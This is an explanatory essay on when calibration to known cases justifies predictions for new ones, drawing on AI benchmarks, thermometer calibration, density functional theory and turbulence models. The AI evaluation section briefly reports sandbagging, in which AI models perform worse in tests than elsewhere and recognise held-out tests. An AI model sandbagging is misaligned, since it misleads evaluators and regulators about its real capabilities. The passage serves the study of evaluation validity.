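# Whether evaluations tuned on known cases predict new ones

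## What it means for a tuned evaluation to predict a new case

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. An evaluation suite is a set of such tests with their prompts, graders and scoring rules. Designers often refine a suite by running it on AI models whose abilities and faults they already know. They fix problems such as an ambiguous question or a grader that passes an obvious failure, then rerun the suite until the results come out as they should. Scientists who build simulation models (computer models of physical systems, such as a molecule, the air around a wing or the climate) have long worked in much the same way, adjusting numbers in the program until its output matches measurements. The cases they care about most are usually ones nobody has measured yet. It is an old and still partly open question when a good match on the known cases is a reason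 to trust the result on the unknown ones.

Calibration, or tuning, means changing parameters, prompts, graders or test items until the result matches known cases. Validation means checking the calibrated simulation model or evaluation against cases that were not used to calibrate it. Practitioners confuse the two. Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, point out that researchers in structural dynamics have mostly used "model validation" to mean tuning unknown parameters to match test results.

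### A thermometer set at two points

A platinum resistance thermometer contains a piece of platinum whose electrical resistance rises as it warms. Suppose a maker measures the resistance in melting ice and in boiling water, marks the two values 0 and 100 °C, and draws a straight line through them to get every other temperature. Engineering ToolBox's *Pt100*, a reference table for one such sensor, lists 100.00 ohms at 0 °C and 138.50 ohms at 100 °C, so each degree on the maker's scale stands for 0.385 ohms. The thermometer is exactly right at both marks because the maker set the scale to match them. At a true 50 °C the resistance is 119.40 ohms, and the scale gives 50.4 °C. At a true 400 °C the resistance is 247.06 ohms, and the scale gives 382 °C, 18 degrees too low.

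The cause is a slight bend. Above zero, the resistance at temperature $t$ follows

$$R_t = R_0\,(1 + At + Bt^2)$$

where $R_0$ is the resistance at 0 degrees, $A = 3.9083 \times 10^{-3}$ and $B = -5.775 \times 10^{-7}$. Reading this curve off the maker's straight line gives an error, in degrees, of

$$\frac{B}{A+100B}\;t\,(t-100) \approx -0.00015\;t\,(t-100)$$

The product $t(t-100)$ is zero at 0 and at 100 however large the bend is, so a perfect match at those two marks gives no information about the bend. Between the marks the error stays below 0.4 degrees. Above 100 it grows, and at 400 it is 48 times as large as at 50.

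Platinum is a lucky choice, because other thermometers can be right at two known points and wrong between them. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of slides on Hasok Chang's book about the history of the thermometer, gives the readings of thermometers filled with different liquids, all marked at 0 and 100. When the mercury thermometer shows 50, the alcohol one shows 44 and the water one 26. A maker who picked water could not have discovered the problem from the two marks alone. Above 100, even two mercury thermometers can disagree. The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault reported in 1847 that mercury in one kind of crystal and mercury in ordinary glass agreed to the second decimal at 100 degrees, but at 350 degrees on an air thermometer, the first showed 360.5 and the second 354.

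If the thermometer's maker also measures the resistance at 50 degrees but leaves that measurement out when drawing the scale, 50 is a held-out case, a known case kept back as a test. The reading at 400 is a novel case, meaning that it comes from a kind, period or source that the calibration data did not contain. The maker would be overfitting if they took twenty slightly inaccurate measurements and bent the scale to pass through every one. The scale would then reproduce the errors in those measurements and be less accurate everywhere else. If a laboratory sells its thermometer to a foundry, the mix of temperatures changes while the instrument stays the same. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases used for calibration and the cases met in use.

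A case held out from tuning is not necessarily a new kind of case. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) took a table of AI models' scores on many benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), hid some of the known scores, and predicted them from the others with a median error of 4.6 points. This is a fair test of filling gaps in the table, but it provides little evidence about predicting scores on a benchmark unlike any in the table, because every hidden score came from the same collection as the visible ones. The paper also compared seven ways of transforming the data and twelve prediction methods, then chose the best. If the same hidden scores guided that choice, they also played a small part in the tuning.

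### What gets tuned

Scientists tune the parameters of simulation models to measurements, but they want to support claims about how a physical system will behave under conditions nobody has measured. Oberkampf and colleagues reserve the word "prediction" for such claims. They treat a past match with experiment as a historical fact from which an engineer may infer something about a new condition, strongly where the physics is simple and weakly where it is not. They also note that several errors in a simulation can cancel one another, making it look successful. Those errors may not cancel under new conditions.

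Developers can also tune the AI model itself to a benchmark, by training it on similar tasks or by trying several versions and keeping the one that scores best. The claim is then that the model will do well on users' own tasks of the same kind. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, imagine a coding benchmark whose makers copied the problems from a popular tutorial site. The models with the highest scores are those whose training data included the site. Their scores are very consistent from one run to the next, but they measure the models' memory of the problems.

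The third possibility is to tune the evaluation. Its designers can change the items, the prompts that present them, the grader, or the threshold above which a score counts as a failure. Truong and Koyejo recommend writing items, trying them on a sample of AI models, discarding or rewriting those with poor statistics, and repeating until the pool is good enough. One reason to flag an item in their worked simulation is a correlation below 0.2 between getting that item right and the total score. This is sensible practice, but it also fits the items to the sample. The surviving items are those that distinguished well between the AI models in the sample, and a later generation of AI models may differ from one another in other ways.

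The same issue arises with graders. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites an automatic checker for agents (AI models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools) with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95 on 450 hand-labelled runs. That means 99% of the runs it accepted deserved acceptance, and it accepted 95% of the runs that deserved it. These figures predict its performance on new runs of the same sort only if nobody adjusted the checker using those 450. The paper also cites an AI model used as a grader on 30 industrial scenarios. Its agreement score was 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 among human experts.

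Designers of a tuned evaluation want to claim that it will give the right verdict on an AI model whose abilities or faults nobody knows yet. This is a claim about the evaluation as a measuring instrument, and it can be false even when the AI model under test has no connection to the benchmark. In practice, developers may be tuning their AI models to a suite while the suite's designers are tuning it to those same models. A rising score is then hard to interpret, because both the models and the suite have changed.

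### Kinds of validity

For most of a century, psychologists have debated what makes a test score meaningful, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, treat validity as depending on the claim someone draws from a score, so the same test can be valid for a modest claim and invalid for a more ambitious one. If an AI model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can also do textbook linear algebra, but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs.

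Content validity means that a test covers the ability it is meant to measure, so a "reasoning" benchmark made up entirely of arithmetic word problems lacks it. Criterion validity means that scores agree with an outside standard, and it can be concurrent or predictive. An automatic coding test has concurrent validity if its scores match expert reviews of the same code today, and predictive validity if they forecast how useful a coding assistant will be to developers over the following months. Construct validity means that a test measures the ability in its name, and many tests of agents do badly by that standard. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) cites a review of ten widely used agent tests, seven of which had serious faults. Either a trivial agent could pass without the ability in question, or the grader gave credit for wrong results.

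Predictive validity, the degree to which a score obtained now forecasts an outcome observed later or elsewhere, is the property that matters most for new cases. It is partly independent of the others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that tests of a benchmark's structure and tests of its predictive power disagree about economic benchmarks for frontier AI. A score can also forecast well for reasons nobody understands, and the forecast may fail when those reasons change. Sometimes there is no outcome to check the score against. Truong and Koyejo observe that anyone who already had a perfect measure of reasoning ability would not need the benchmark. Regnault had the same problem with temperature, so he tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other, and found that air thermometers did but mercury ones did not. Such a check can expose a bad instrument, but it cannot prove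 that a good one is right.

Patel and colleagues measure predictive validity by ranking systems on public cases, ranking them again on unseen ones, and correlating the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Their main data come from a contest with 149 teams, in which the organisers scored entries on a public leaderboard and then on hidden cases. For planning tasks, the correlation over 20 teams was 0.69. For execution tasks it was −0.13, but this covered only 13 teams and had a plausible range from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the execution result is almost uninformative. Patel and colleagues propose 0.85 as the threshold above which their worry about leaderboards would no longer apply. The planning correlation is below that threshold, although the upper end of its range reaches it.

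In the planning tasks, the order of the teams stayed fairly stable on the hidden cases, although the average score dropped by 11.3 points. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* defends the general practice of trusting rankings over scores, arguing that stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change the order. A reliable ranking is enough for a company choosing between two agents, but not for a regulator who wants to know whether an AI model meets a safety threshold, because a model can be safer than its rival and still be dangerous.

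### How far away the new cases are

The most modest claim is about new cases of the same kind. Statistics gives a clear account of when a held-out score supports it. For an AI model $f$ and $n$ test cases with inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, the score is an average error,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong each answer is. What people want to know is $R(f)$, the average error over all the cases that could have turned up. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions under which the first number is a good estimate of the second. The test cases must be independent of the AI model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. And there must be enough of them. If all three hold, nobody needs a theory of what the AI model is doing.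 But the result covers only that distribution.

A claim about new kinds of case needs further support. Oberkampf and colleagues compare the region where engineers have tested a simulation with the region where they intend to use it. For most engineering design, the tested region covers the intended one. The two partly overlap for the crash behaviour of a new car body or a probe entering another planet's atmosphere. For some systems where failure would be catastrophic, they do not overlap at all, because nobody can run a closely related experiment. In those cases, Oberkampf and colleagues doubt that calibration is even a convincing place to start. They want simulations that get the right answers for the right reasons, since only the reasons might carry over to new cases. For example, a maker who knows about the bend in the platinum thermometer can correct its reading at 400, which is impossible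 knowing only that the two marks fit.

For a thermometer, the distance between a new case and the known ones can be measured in degrees. The National Academies' *Glossary of Terms Related to Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification* separates predictions inside the validated conditions from predictions outside them, but notes that it may be hard to tell which kind one is making. This is harder still for AI tasks. Patel and colleagues propose testing industrial agents at three increasing distances from the known cases: on a held-out random sample of scenarios, on a different kind of machine (ranking agents on chillers and testing them on hydraulic pumps), and on the original tasks with new wording, new labels or irrelevant detail added. They count the last as the most distant, though it leaves the task unchanged, and one could easily argue for the opposite order. Real use can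 bring all of these changes at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a medical study in which AI models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

The hardest claim concerns cases that react to being tested. An AI model may behave differently in a test, unlike platinum, whose resistance is the same whether or not anyone is checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have observed "sandbagging" in experiments, where an AI model does worse in an evaluation than elsewhere. Holding back more cases doesn't solve this by itself, because the model can recognise those as tests too. Developers also react to tests. Truong and Koyejo describe a case in which a safety benchmark becomes a condition of regulatory approval, and companies learn to do well on its items while the dangers it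 was supposed to represent remain.

A report of success on known cases is hard to judge without four facts: what the developers tuned, what they held back, how far the new cases lay from the old, and how the predictions came out. What they held back can be unclear, because researchers who consult one test set for years let it shape their choices, and climate scientists disagree about whether data used in fitting can still count as evidence. In the thermometer example, the maker tuned a straight line to two marks and held back the reading at 50, which came out 0.4 degrees too high. The new case lay 300 degrees beyond the upper mark, and the prediction was 18 degrees too low.

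## Density functionals fitted to databases of known molecules

Density functional theory (DFT) computes the energy and structure of molecules and materials from quantum mechanics. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (Yang, 2026) calls it the main workhorse of computational chemistry and materials science, and *Quantifying Density Errors in DFT* (2018) puts the number of scientific papers that use it at more than 30,000 a year. One term in the theory has no known usable formula. Chemists have spent decades tuning approximations to that term on molecules whose energies they already know, to compute the energies of molecules nobody has measured.

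Exact solutions of the quantum equations are out of reach for all but the smallest systems, because every electron repels every other. DFT works instead with the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point in space. Hohenberg and Kohn proved in 1964 that this density fixes the energy of a molecule in its lowest-energy state. In the form that chemists use, the energy for a density $\rho$ has four parts, which Voss (2024), in *Machine learning for accuracy in density functional approximations*, writes as

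$$E_{\text{total}}[\rho] = T_{\text{KS}}[\rho] + E_{\text{ext}}[\rho] + E_{\text{H}}[\rho] + E_{\text{XC}}[\rho]$$

$T_{\text{KS}}$ is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that do not interact but have the same density as the real ones. $E_{\text{ext}}$ is the energy of attraction to the atomic nuclei, and $E_{\text{H}}$ is the energy of the density's electrical repulsion with itself. A computer can calculate these three. The exchange-correlation functional, $E_{\text{XC}}$, gives the rest of the energy, including the effect of electrons' tendency to stay apart. A functional is a rule that turns a whole function, here the density, into a single number. The exact functional is the same for every molecule and solid, but nobody knows it, so most programs offer hundreds of approximations, which chemists also call functionals.

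Chemists regard an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol) as good enough for most purposes and call this chemical accuracy. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of ten. For small molecules, coupled cluster, a method much slower than density functional calculations, can reach chemical accuracy. Its results and laboratory measurements are the known cases on which developers tune functionals.

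### Deriving a functional and fitting one

Physicists can prove some facts about the exact functional without knowing its formula, and one school of designers builds approximations that obey as many of these constraints as possible. PBE, a widely used functional from 1996, has no parameters fitted to chemical data. *Strongly Constrained and Appropriately Normed Semilocal Density Functional* (Sun, Ruzsinszky and Perdew, 2015) introduced SCAN, which satisfies every exact constraint that a functional of its type can. The constraints left some choices open, and SCAN's designers made these by calibrating it on simple systems such as single atoms, not on the bonds that chemists want to predict.

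The other school fits parameters to reference energies. A simple case is a hybrid functional, which mixes two ways of computing the exchange part of the energy. One is an expensive method from an older theory, Hartree–Fock, and the other is a cheap estimate from the density:

$$E_{\text{XC}}(a) = a\,E_{\text{x}}^{\text{HF}} + (1-a)\,E_{\text{x}}^{\text{DFT}} + E_{\text{c}}^{\text{DFT}}$$

To choose $a$, a developer collects $N$ reactions with known energies, guesses a value, computes every reaction, and averages the errors:

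$$\text{MAD}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|E_i(a) - E_i^{\text{ref}}\big|$$

The developer then changes $a$ and repeats until this mean absolute deviation stops falling. B3LYP, for many years the most popular functional in chemistry, has three mixing parameters. The Minnesota functionals, which Donald Truhlar's group has developed since 2005, have much more flexible formulas with up to dozens of parameters. *Structure and dynamics of liquid water from ab initio simulations* describes how the group fitted them to large collections of reference energies and says they are popular because they perform well across many kinds of chemistry.

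Developers also tune a functional when they choose between formulas. Mardirossian and Head-Gordon made this step unusually visible with a functional called ωB97M-V. They fitted about ten billion candidate formulas to 870 reference energies, used another 2,964 to help choose one with 12 parameters, and tested it on a further 1,152. Only the last 1,152 were fully held out, because the 2,964 energies affected which formula they chose, even though they weren't used to set its parameters.

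### One collection for ranking and training

Functionals are usually tested on GMTKN55, which Goerigk, Grimme and colleagues published in 2017. It contains 1,505 relative energies (energy differences between two states, such as the start and end of a reaction) in 55 subsets. Of these, 595 concern weak attractions within or between molecules, 243 are reaction energies and 194 are reaction barriers. The other 473 are basic properties, such as the energy needed to split a molecule into atoms. *Identifying and embedding transferability in data-driven representations of chemical space* (Gould, Chan and colleagues, 2024) points out that two thirds of the entries involve only carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine. None involves a transition metal such as iron or copper, although many industrial catalysts and enzymes depend on these metals.

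Chemists rank functionals by their average error on the GMTKN55 database, and developers also train new functionals on parts of it. If the same entries serve both purposes, the ranking partly measures the quality of a fit. The choice of entries matters too. *Why Density Functionals Should Not Be Judged Primarily by Atomization Energies* (Perdew, Sun and colleagues, 2015) explains that a functional's errors in atomization energies, the energies needed to separate molecules into free atoms, do not correlate with its other errors. Most molecules have their electron spins paired, while many free atoms do not, so these energies are unusually sensitive to how a functional handles unpaired spins, which hardly matters in most reactions.

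### Better energies and worse densities

A functional gives an electron density as well as an energy. Developers had mostly tuned functionals to give accurate energies and assumed that the densities would improve too. In 2017 Medvedev and four colleagues published a test of that assumption in *Science*. They used 128 functionals, old and new, to compute the densities of 14 atoms and ions with two, four or ten electrons. They compared each result with a coupled-cluster density, checking the density itself, how steeply it changes from point to point, and how sharply it curves.

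The densities improved with the theory until the early 2000s, then got worse on average, although published energies kept improving. *Studies of electron density lead to discovery of disturbing trends* (2017), a release from the researchers' institute, describes the lowest-ranked functionals as either older than 1985 or purely fitted. For most of the fitted ones, developers had tuned about 20 parameters to the energies and shapes of at most a few hundred molecules. The best functionals all came from theory, and different groups derived them in several ways.

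A good energy can come from a bad density because errors cancel. Write $\tilde{E}$ and $\tilde{\rho}$ for the approximate energy rule and the density it produces, and $E$ and $\rho$ for the exact ones. Then

$$\tilde{E}[\tilde{\rho}] - E[\rho] = \big(\tilde{E}[\rho] - E[\rho]\big) + \big(\tilde{E}[\tilde{\rho}] - \tilde{E}[\rho]\big)$$

The first bracket is the error the functional would make on the exact density, and the second is the effect of using its own density instead. The program picks the density with the lowest energy, so the second bracket is never positive. If a functional puts the energy of the exact density too high, a wrong density can therefore offset the error. Fitting to energies favors this cancellation as much as it favors accuracy. Oberkampf and colleagues worried about the same kind of cancellation in engineering simulations.

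Kasper Kepp argued in a preprint, *Density Functional Theory is Not Straying from the Path* (2017), that Medvedev's result rested on very compact, highly charged ions and on functionals from a single group, while other recent functionals did well. He also objected that Medvedev's team had compared density errors on these ions with energy errors on other systems. In the version published in *Science*, *Comment on "Density functional theory is straying from the path"*, he concluded from the ions' own energies that the straying was not chemically relevant. Lehtola (2017), in *interesting article in Science on DFT*, a post to a chemists' mailing list, suggested a narrower summary, that Minnesota functionals fail to reproduce the densities of small atoms and positive ions. Medvedev's team replied to Kepp in *Science*, and at least seven more papers on the dispute appeared that year.

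Much of the disagreement comes from the design of the test, which changed two things at once. It measured densities, which developers had not fitted, and it used new systems, including ions that chemists rarely need to know about, such as a fluorine atom stripped of five electrons. The failure shows that good energies on ordinary molecules don't guarantee good densities on extreme ions, but it doesn't show which of the two changes caused it. The team also dropped negative ions from the test after John Perdew, who joined as an author, said they made the comparison unsound. He may well have been right, but he had designed some of the theory-based functionals being compared.

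Fitting to energies does not always spoil densities. *The Best DFT Functional Is the Ensemble of Functionals* describes weighted mixtures of existing functionals, with the weights fitted to energies alone. On 16 atoms and small molecules, the mixtures' density errors were about equal to the median error of the functionals they combined. This is consistent with Medvedev's worry being more about very flexible formulas than about fitting itself.

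Large molecules are a more ordinary kind of new case. In 2026, *Benchmarking Nanoscale Noncovalent Complexes at the Two-Hundred-Atom Scale with Converged Local CCSD(T)* tested functionals on the attraction between molecules in complexes of about 200 atoms. Four Minnesota functionals had typical errors of 3.3 to 4.9 kcal/mol, noticeably larger than on small complexes. The newest of the four, MN15, did worst, with an error of 11.6 kcal/mol in one case. *MN15* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2016) had reported broadly accurate results for it, including on noncovalent interactions. But three functionals that other researchers had recommended for such problems had errors of 2.8 to 3.2 kcal/mol, hardly better than the best Minnesota functional. The reference values were also in doubt. An earlier comparison, which took its reference values from a different approximation to coupled cluster, had ranked PW6B95-D4,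 one of the four Minnesota functionals, first for large complexes.

### How much an average depends on a few entries

Weymuth and Reiher (2022), in *The Transferability Limits of Static Benchmarks*, tested whether a large benchmark's results depend on which entries it happens to include. They removed one entry at a time from Mardirossian and Head-Gordon's collection of 4,986 reference energies and recomputed each functional's root mean square deviation, the square root of its average squared error.

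PBE has a root-mean-square error of 7.1 kcal/mol over the full collection of 4,986 entries. Removing almost any single entry makes no difference, but removing one particular entry lowers the error to 6.9, because PBE misses that energy by 122 kcal/mol. That entry contributes 3.0 to a mean square error of about 50, or 6% of the total. For a better functional, B97M-rV, it contributes about 13%. Removing each functional's ten worst entries lowers the error by 17% for PBE and 31% for B97M-rV. When Weymuth and Reiher removed PBE's ten worst entries, B97M-rV rose from 31st to 10th in the rankings and another functional, SOGGA11-X, fell from 44th to 64th.

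Nobody would be allowed to delete their worst results, but Weymuth and Reiher point out that a collection can lack such entries by accident, for example because nobody could compute accurate references for them. Dropping ten entries at random would change very little, though, so 17% and 31% are more like upper limits. Much of the effect also comes from squaring the errors. The troublesome entry is a total energy of about −330,914 kcal/mol. Its error of 122 kcal/mol is only 0.04% of that total and would add just 0.02 kcal/mol to a plain average of absolute errors.

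They also argue that the errors of any functional are uneven across chemistry, so a single average overstates the error for some molecules and understates it for others. ωB97M-V was the best functional of its class over the whole collection, yet it did worse than PBE0, which has no fitted parameters, on the relative energies of different forms of 20- and 24-atom carbon molecules. Choosing better entries can't fix this, since even a benchmark made of known hard cases would exaggerate the errors in many everyday applications.

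GMTKN55's designers weighted errors to try to balance large and small ones. Weymuth and Reiher call this fundamentally flawed, because a chemist who needs a particular energy cares about the real error, not a rescaled one. The weights seem to matter little for training. Gould and colleagues tuned one family of functionals with and without a weighting scheme, and each version came within 1% of the best possible score on the other's measure. This result doesn't address Weymuth and Reiher's objection to treating a weighted score as a forecast.

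Weymuth and Reiher propose replacing fixed benchmarks with rolling ones. A chemist computes accurate references for some of the molecules under study, measures the functional's error on those, and adds new references when the work moves to different molecules. Accurate references take a lot of computation, so they suggest training a statistical model to predict the error and its uncertainty, and computing a new reference only where the uncertainty is high.

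In *A Transferable Recommender Approach for Selecting the Best Density Functional Approximations*, Duan, Nandy and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on 300 transition-metal compounds to predict the error of each of 48 functionals. For each new compound, they then used the functional with the smallest predicted error. On 152 held-out compounds, the average error was 2.1 kcal/mol, compared with 6.2 kcal/mol for the single functional with the best average. For one cobalt compound, that functional was wrong by 9.2 kcal/mol, while the recommended one, which ranked 37th of the 48 on average, was wrong by 0.1 kcal/mol. The method worked about as well on compounds from published laboratory work that were chemically different from the training compounds.

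### Random molecules as training data

If the choice of known cases matters so much, perhaps some sets prepare a functional for new cases better than others. Gould and colleagues set out to measure this. They took a family of functionals with between one and seven adjustable parameters, tuned it on a set $A$, and computed its error on another set $B$. They then divided by the lowest error that the same formula could reach on $B$ when tuned on $B$ itself:

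$$T_{B@A} = \frac{\text{MAD}_{B@A}}{\text{MAD}_{B@B}}$$

(A tiny constant, omitted here, keeps the ratio stable when errors are near zero.) A value of 1 means training on $A$ lost nothing, and a value of 3 means the error is three times as large as it had to be. Dividing separates the effect of a bad choice of training data from the limits of the formula itself.

Most of the ratios were close to 1 with one parameter, but many were above 3 with seven. One training set, of 21 ionisation energies (the energy needed to remove an electron), was enough to fix three parameters but not seven. Tuned on those 21 values, the three-parameter version had an average error of 1.91 kcal/mol over all of GMTKN55, against a best possible 1.84. The seven-parameter version, tuned on the same values, lost more than 1 kcal/mol of accuracy on three quarters of the organic subsets.

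The ratio also depends on which database is used for tuning and which for testing. A functional tuned on reaction energies predicted barriers almost as well as one tuned on barriers, but tuning on barriers gave poor reaction energies. Gould and colleagues traced this to how the errors change as the parameters move away from their best values. Barrier errors change little, so almost any sensible setting predicts barriers well, while reaction energy errors rise steeply. Good results on barriers are therefore weak evidence that the parameters are right.

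Among the 55 subsets, MB16-43 stood out for training, though it has only 43 entries. A computer program made its molecules by putting atoms together at random, within some limits, and letting each structure settle into a stable shape. Chemists had chosen the molecules in all the other subsets. Gould and colleagues imagine art students and chemistry students drawing molecules for a training set, and argue that the art students' functional would perform better, because chemists keep drawing the same kinds of structure. They compared MB16-43, their "mindless" set, with a "mindful" set of 48 reactions of two familiar kinds. The table gives the errors, in kcal/mol, of a seven-parameter functional on six test sets.

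| Test set | Trained on the test set itself | Trained on T100 | Trained on random molecules | Trained on chemists' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling small molecules apart (W4-11) | 2.58 | 4.58 | 6.85 | 57.38 |
| Water clusters (WATER27) | 0.08 | 0.82 | 4.82 | 6.08 |
| Reaction barriers (BH76) | 1.41 | 3.70 | 3.11 | 4.96 |
| Weak attractions (S66) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Rearranging large molecules (ISOL24) | 0.36 | 1.36 | 1.65 | 0.86 |
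| Barriers with transition metals (TMB) | 1.21 | 4.83 | 5.75 | 4.37 |

The random molecules avoided the severe failure in the top row, but the chemists' set did better on large molecules changing shape. That isn't surprising, since the chemists' set consists of rearrangements and one classic ring-forming reaction. It includes no reactions that pull a molecule apart into atoms, so part of its failure on W4-11 may come from its narrow range of reactions rather than from human taste. Gould and colleagues report that the result held when they swapped in other chemist-made sets, which makes the narrow range less likely to explain the whole effect.

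T100, in the second column of errors, is their attempt to design a good training set. They pooled GMTKN55 with 151 entries on transition metals and used an evolutionary search to produce twenty sets of 100 entries, selecting for good transfer. They chose the set with the best average transfer to the pool's 58 subsets, with a bonus for covering more elements. A seven-parameter functional tuned on T100 does nearly as well on 910 organic entries as one tuned on all 910.

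However, these 910 entries were used to choose the 100 in T100, so they are not held-out cases. Gould and colleagues did hold out a version of the functional with different ingredients, and T100 worked for it too. The set is therefore not tied to a single formula, but they have not shown that it prepares a functional for chemistry outside the pool. The same limitation applies to Truong and Koyejo's advice to refine AI benchmarks by keeping the items that behave well on a sample of AI models.

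### Functionals learned by neural networks

A neural network can replace the formula and learn $E_{\text{XC}}$ from data, with far more parameters than any Minnesota functional. DM21, which Google DeepMind published in 2021, has about half a million. Its developers trained it on organic chemistry and some exact constraints. Gould and colleagues cite later work in which DM21 calculations did not converge for several transition-metal systems, including single atoms. They had expected DM21 to do badly on these systems but were surprised by how badly it did. They think the failure was easier to foresee than it looked, because the ratio $T$ rises so fast between one parameter and seven.

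*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and Vogels, 2025) presents Skala, a more recent functional from Microsoft. Skala was trained on a very large set of accurate calculations and has a reported error of 2.8 kcal/mol on GMTKN55. That beats the best hybrid functionals while needing only as much computation as a simpler type, and accuracy keeps improving with more training data. The 2.8 counts as a prediction only to the extent that GMTKN55's reactions were kept out of the training data and were not used to choose the design. The second condition is hard to meet because the whole field ranks its work on this public benchmark. GMTKN55 also has no transition metals, so it cannot test Skala on the systems where DM21 failed. *AI4X Roadmap* (Dale, Kazeev and colleagues, 2025) still lists the transferability of AI-based functionals as an open question.

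A group at Oxford instead gave up generality on purpose. In *Overfitting by design*, Alaa El-Din, v. Strachwitz and colleagues (May 2026) trained a small neural network to correct one of the simplest functionals for water alone. They used five shapes of a single water molecule for training and three more to monitor it. On the remaining 112 shapes, the average error was within 1 kcal/mol for every kind of energy they tested. These held-out shapes are close to the training ones, with the same three atoms at slightly different distances and angles.

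The water clusters in WATER27 were a harder test. Training on single molecules had neither helped nor hurt the original network, which did about as well as the uncorrected functional. The group then retrained it with one more number, the binding energy of two water molecules, and tested it on the rest of WATER27. It now ranked second among the functionals they compared and was the most accurate on neutral clusters, which contain up to twenty molecules. A network trained from scratch on that one number came last. It had done reasonably well at the numerical precision used in training, but only because it had learned to offset the errors of that precision, and it did worse at higher precision.

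Most of the remaining error came from clusters with an extra or missing proton, which the training had not included. The retrained functional reproduced the pattern of energies across eight arrangements of six-molecule clusters, but PBE and B3LYP did not. When the group split those energies into contributions from single molecules, pairs and triples, the attractions among pairs and triples were much too weak. The good results elsewhere seemed to come partly from errors that cancelled out.

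## Turbulence models calibrated on simple flows

Engineers who compute the flow of air around a wing have a problem much like the chemists'. Physicists have had the exact equations since the nineteenth century, but solving them in full takes too much computation, and the simplified version contains a term with no known formula. Engineers approximate that term with a turbulence model, a set of equations whose constants they calibrate on a few simple flows. They then apply the model to aircraft, cars and turbines, where the flow is seldom simple.

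Turbulent air contains eddies as large as an aircraft's wing and others smaller than a millimetre. A direct numerical simulation computes all of them, which is practical only for small or slow flows. Most engineering calculations instead use the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes equations (RANS), which describe only the average flow. Rumsey and Coleman (2022), in *NASA Symposium on Turbulence Modeling*, report that most specialists expect to need RANS for many decades, partly because designing an aircraft can take thousands of runs.

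### The term that averaging leaves behind

Let $u$ be the air's speed along a wall and $v$ its speed away from the wall. Each is an average plus a fluctuation, $u = U + u'$ and $v = V + v'$. The average of their product is

$$\overline{uv} = UV + \overline{u'v'}$$

The product matters because moving air carries its momentum with it. Each fluctuation averages to zero, but $\overline{u'v'}$ does not, because fast air tends to move toward the wall and slow air away from it. This extra term is the Reynolds stress. Its exact equation contains averages of products of three fluctuations, the equation for those contains averages of products of four, and so on, so a modeller has to introduce an approximation at some point.

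The k-epsilon model, which dates from the 1970s, treats the eddies as an extra viscosity $\nu_t$:

$$-\overline{u'v'} = \nu_t\,\frac{dU}{dy}, \qquad \nu_t = C_\mu\,\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $y$ is the distance from the wall, $k$ is the energy of the fluctuations, and $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which viscosity turns that energy into heat. The average flow feeds energy to the eddies at a rate $P$, so $k$ grows at the rate $P$ and shrinks at the rate $\varepsilon$. The equation for $\varepsilon$ copies this pattern with adjustable constants:

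$$\frac{D\varepsilon}{Dt} = C_1\frac{\varepsilon}{k}P - C_2\frac{\varepsilon^2}{k} + \frac{\partial}{\partial y}\left(\frac{\nu_t}{\sigma_\varepsilon}\frac{\partial\varepsilon}{\partial y}\right)$$

The last term describes how the eddies spread $\varepsilon$ from place to place. The standard values are $C_\mu = 0.09$, $C_1 = 1.44$, $C_2 = 1.92$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon = 1.3$.

### Setting the constants

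In a simple flow, most of these terms vanish and the result depends on only a few constants. Take air that has just passed through a grid in a wind tunnel. Downstream, the average speed is the same everywhere, so nothing feeds the eddies and they die away. The equations reduce to $dk/dt = -\varepsilon$ and $d\varepsilon/dt = -C_2\varepsilon^2/k$, and the solution is

$$k \propto t^{-n}, \qquad n = \frac{1}{C_2 - 1} = \frac{1}{0.92} \approx 1.09$$

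Experiments usually show a somewhat faster decay, with $n$ nearer 1.2 or 1.3, so the standard $C_2$ is a compromise.

The flow near a smooth wall ties the constants together. Over a wide range of conditions, the average speed there rises with the logarithm of the distance from the wall, a result known as the law of the wall. Its gradient is $u_\tau/(\kappa y)$, where $u_\tau$ is a velocity that measures the friction at the wall and $\kappa$ is about 0.41 in experiments. In this layer the Reynolds stress is nearly constant at $u_\tau^2$ and $P$ nearly equals $\varepsilon$, which gives

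$$\varepsilon = \frac{u_\tau^3}{\kappa y}, \qquad k = \frac{u_\tau^2}{\sqrt{C_\mu}}, \qquad \nu_t = \kappa u_\tau y$$

Experimenters find that the stress is about 0.3 times $k$, so $\sqrt{C_\mu}$ is 0.3 and $C_\mu$ is 0.09. When these expressions go into the equation for $\varepsilon$, whose left side is zero here, every $u_\tau$ and $y$ cancels:

$$\kappa^2 = \sqrt{C_\mu}\;\sigma_\varepsilon\,(C_2 - C_1) = 0.3 \times 1.3 \times 0.48 \approx 0.187$$

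That makes $\kappa$ about 0.43, close to the measured value.

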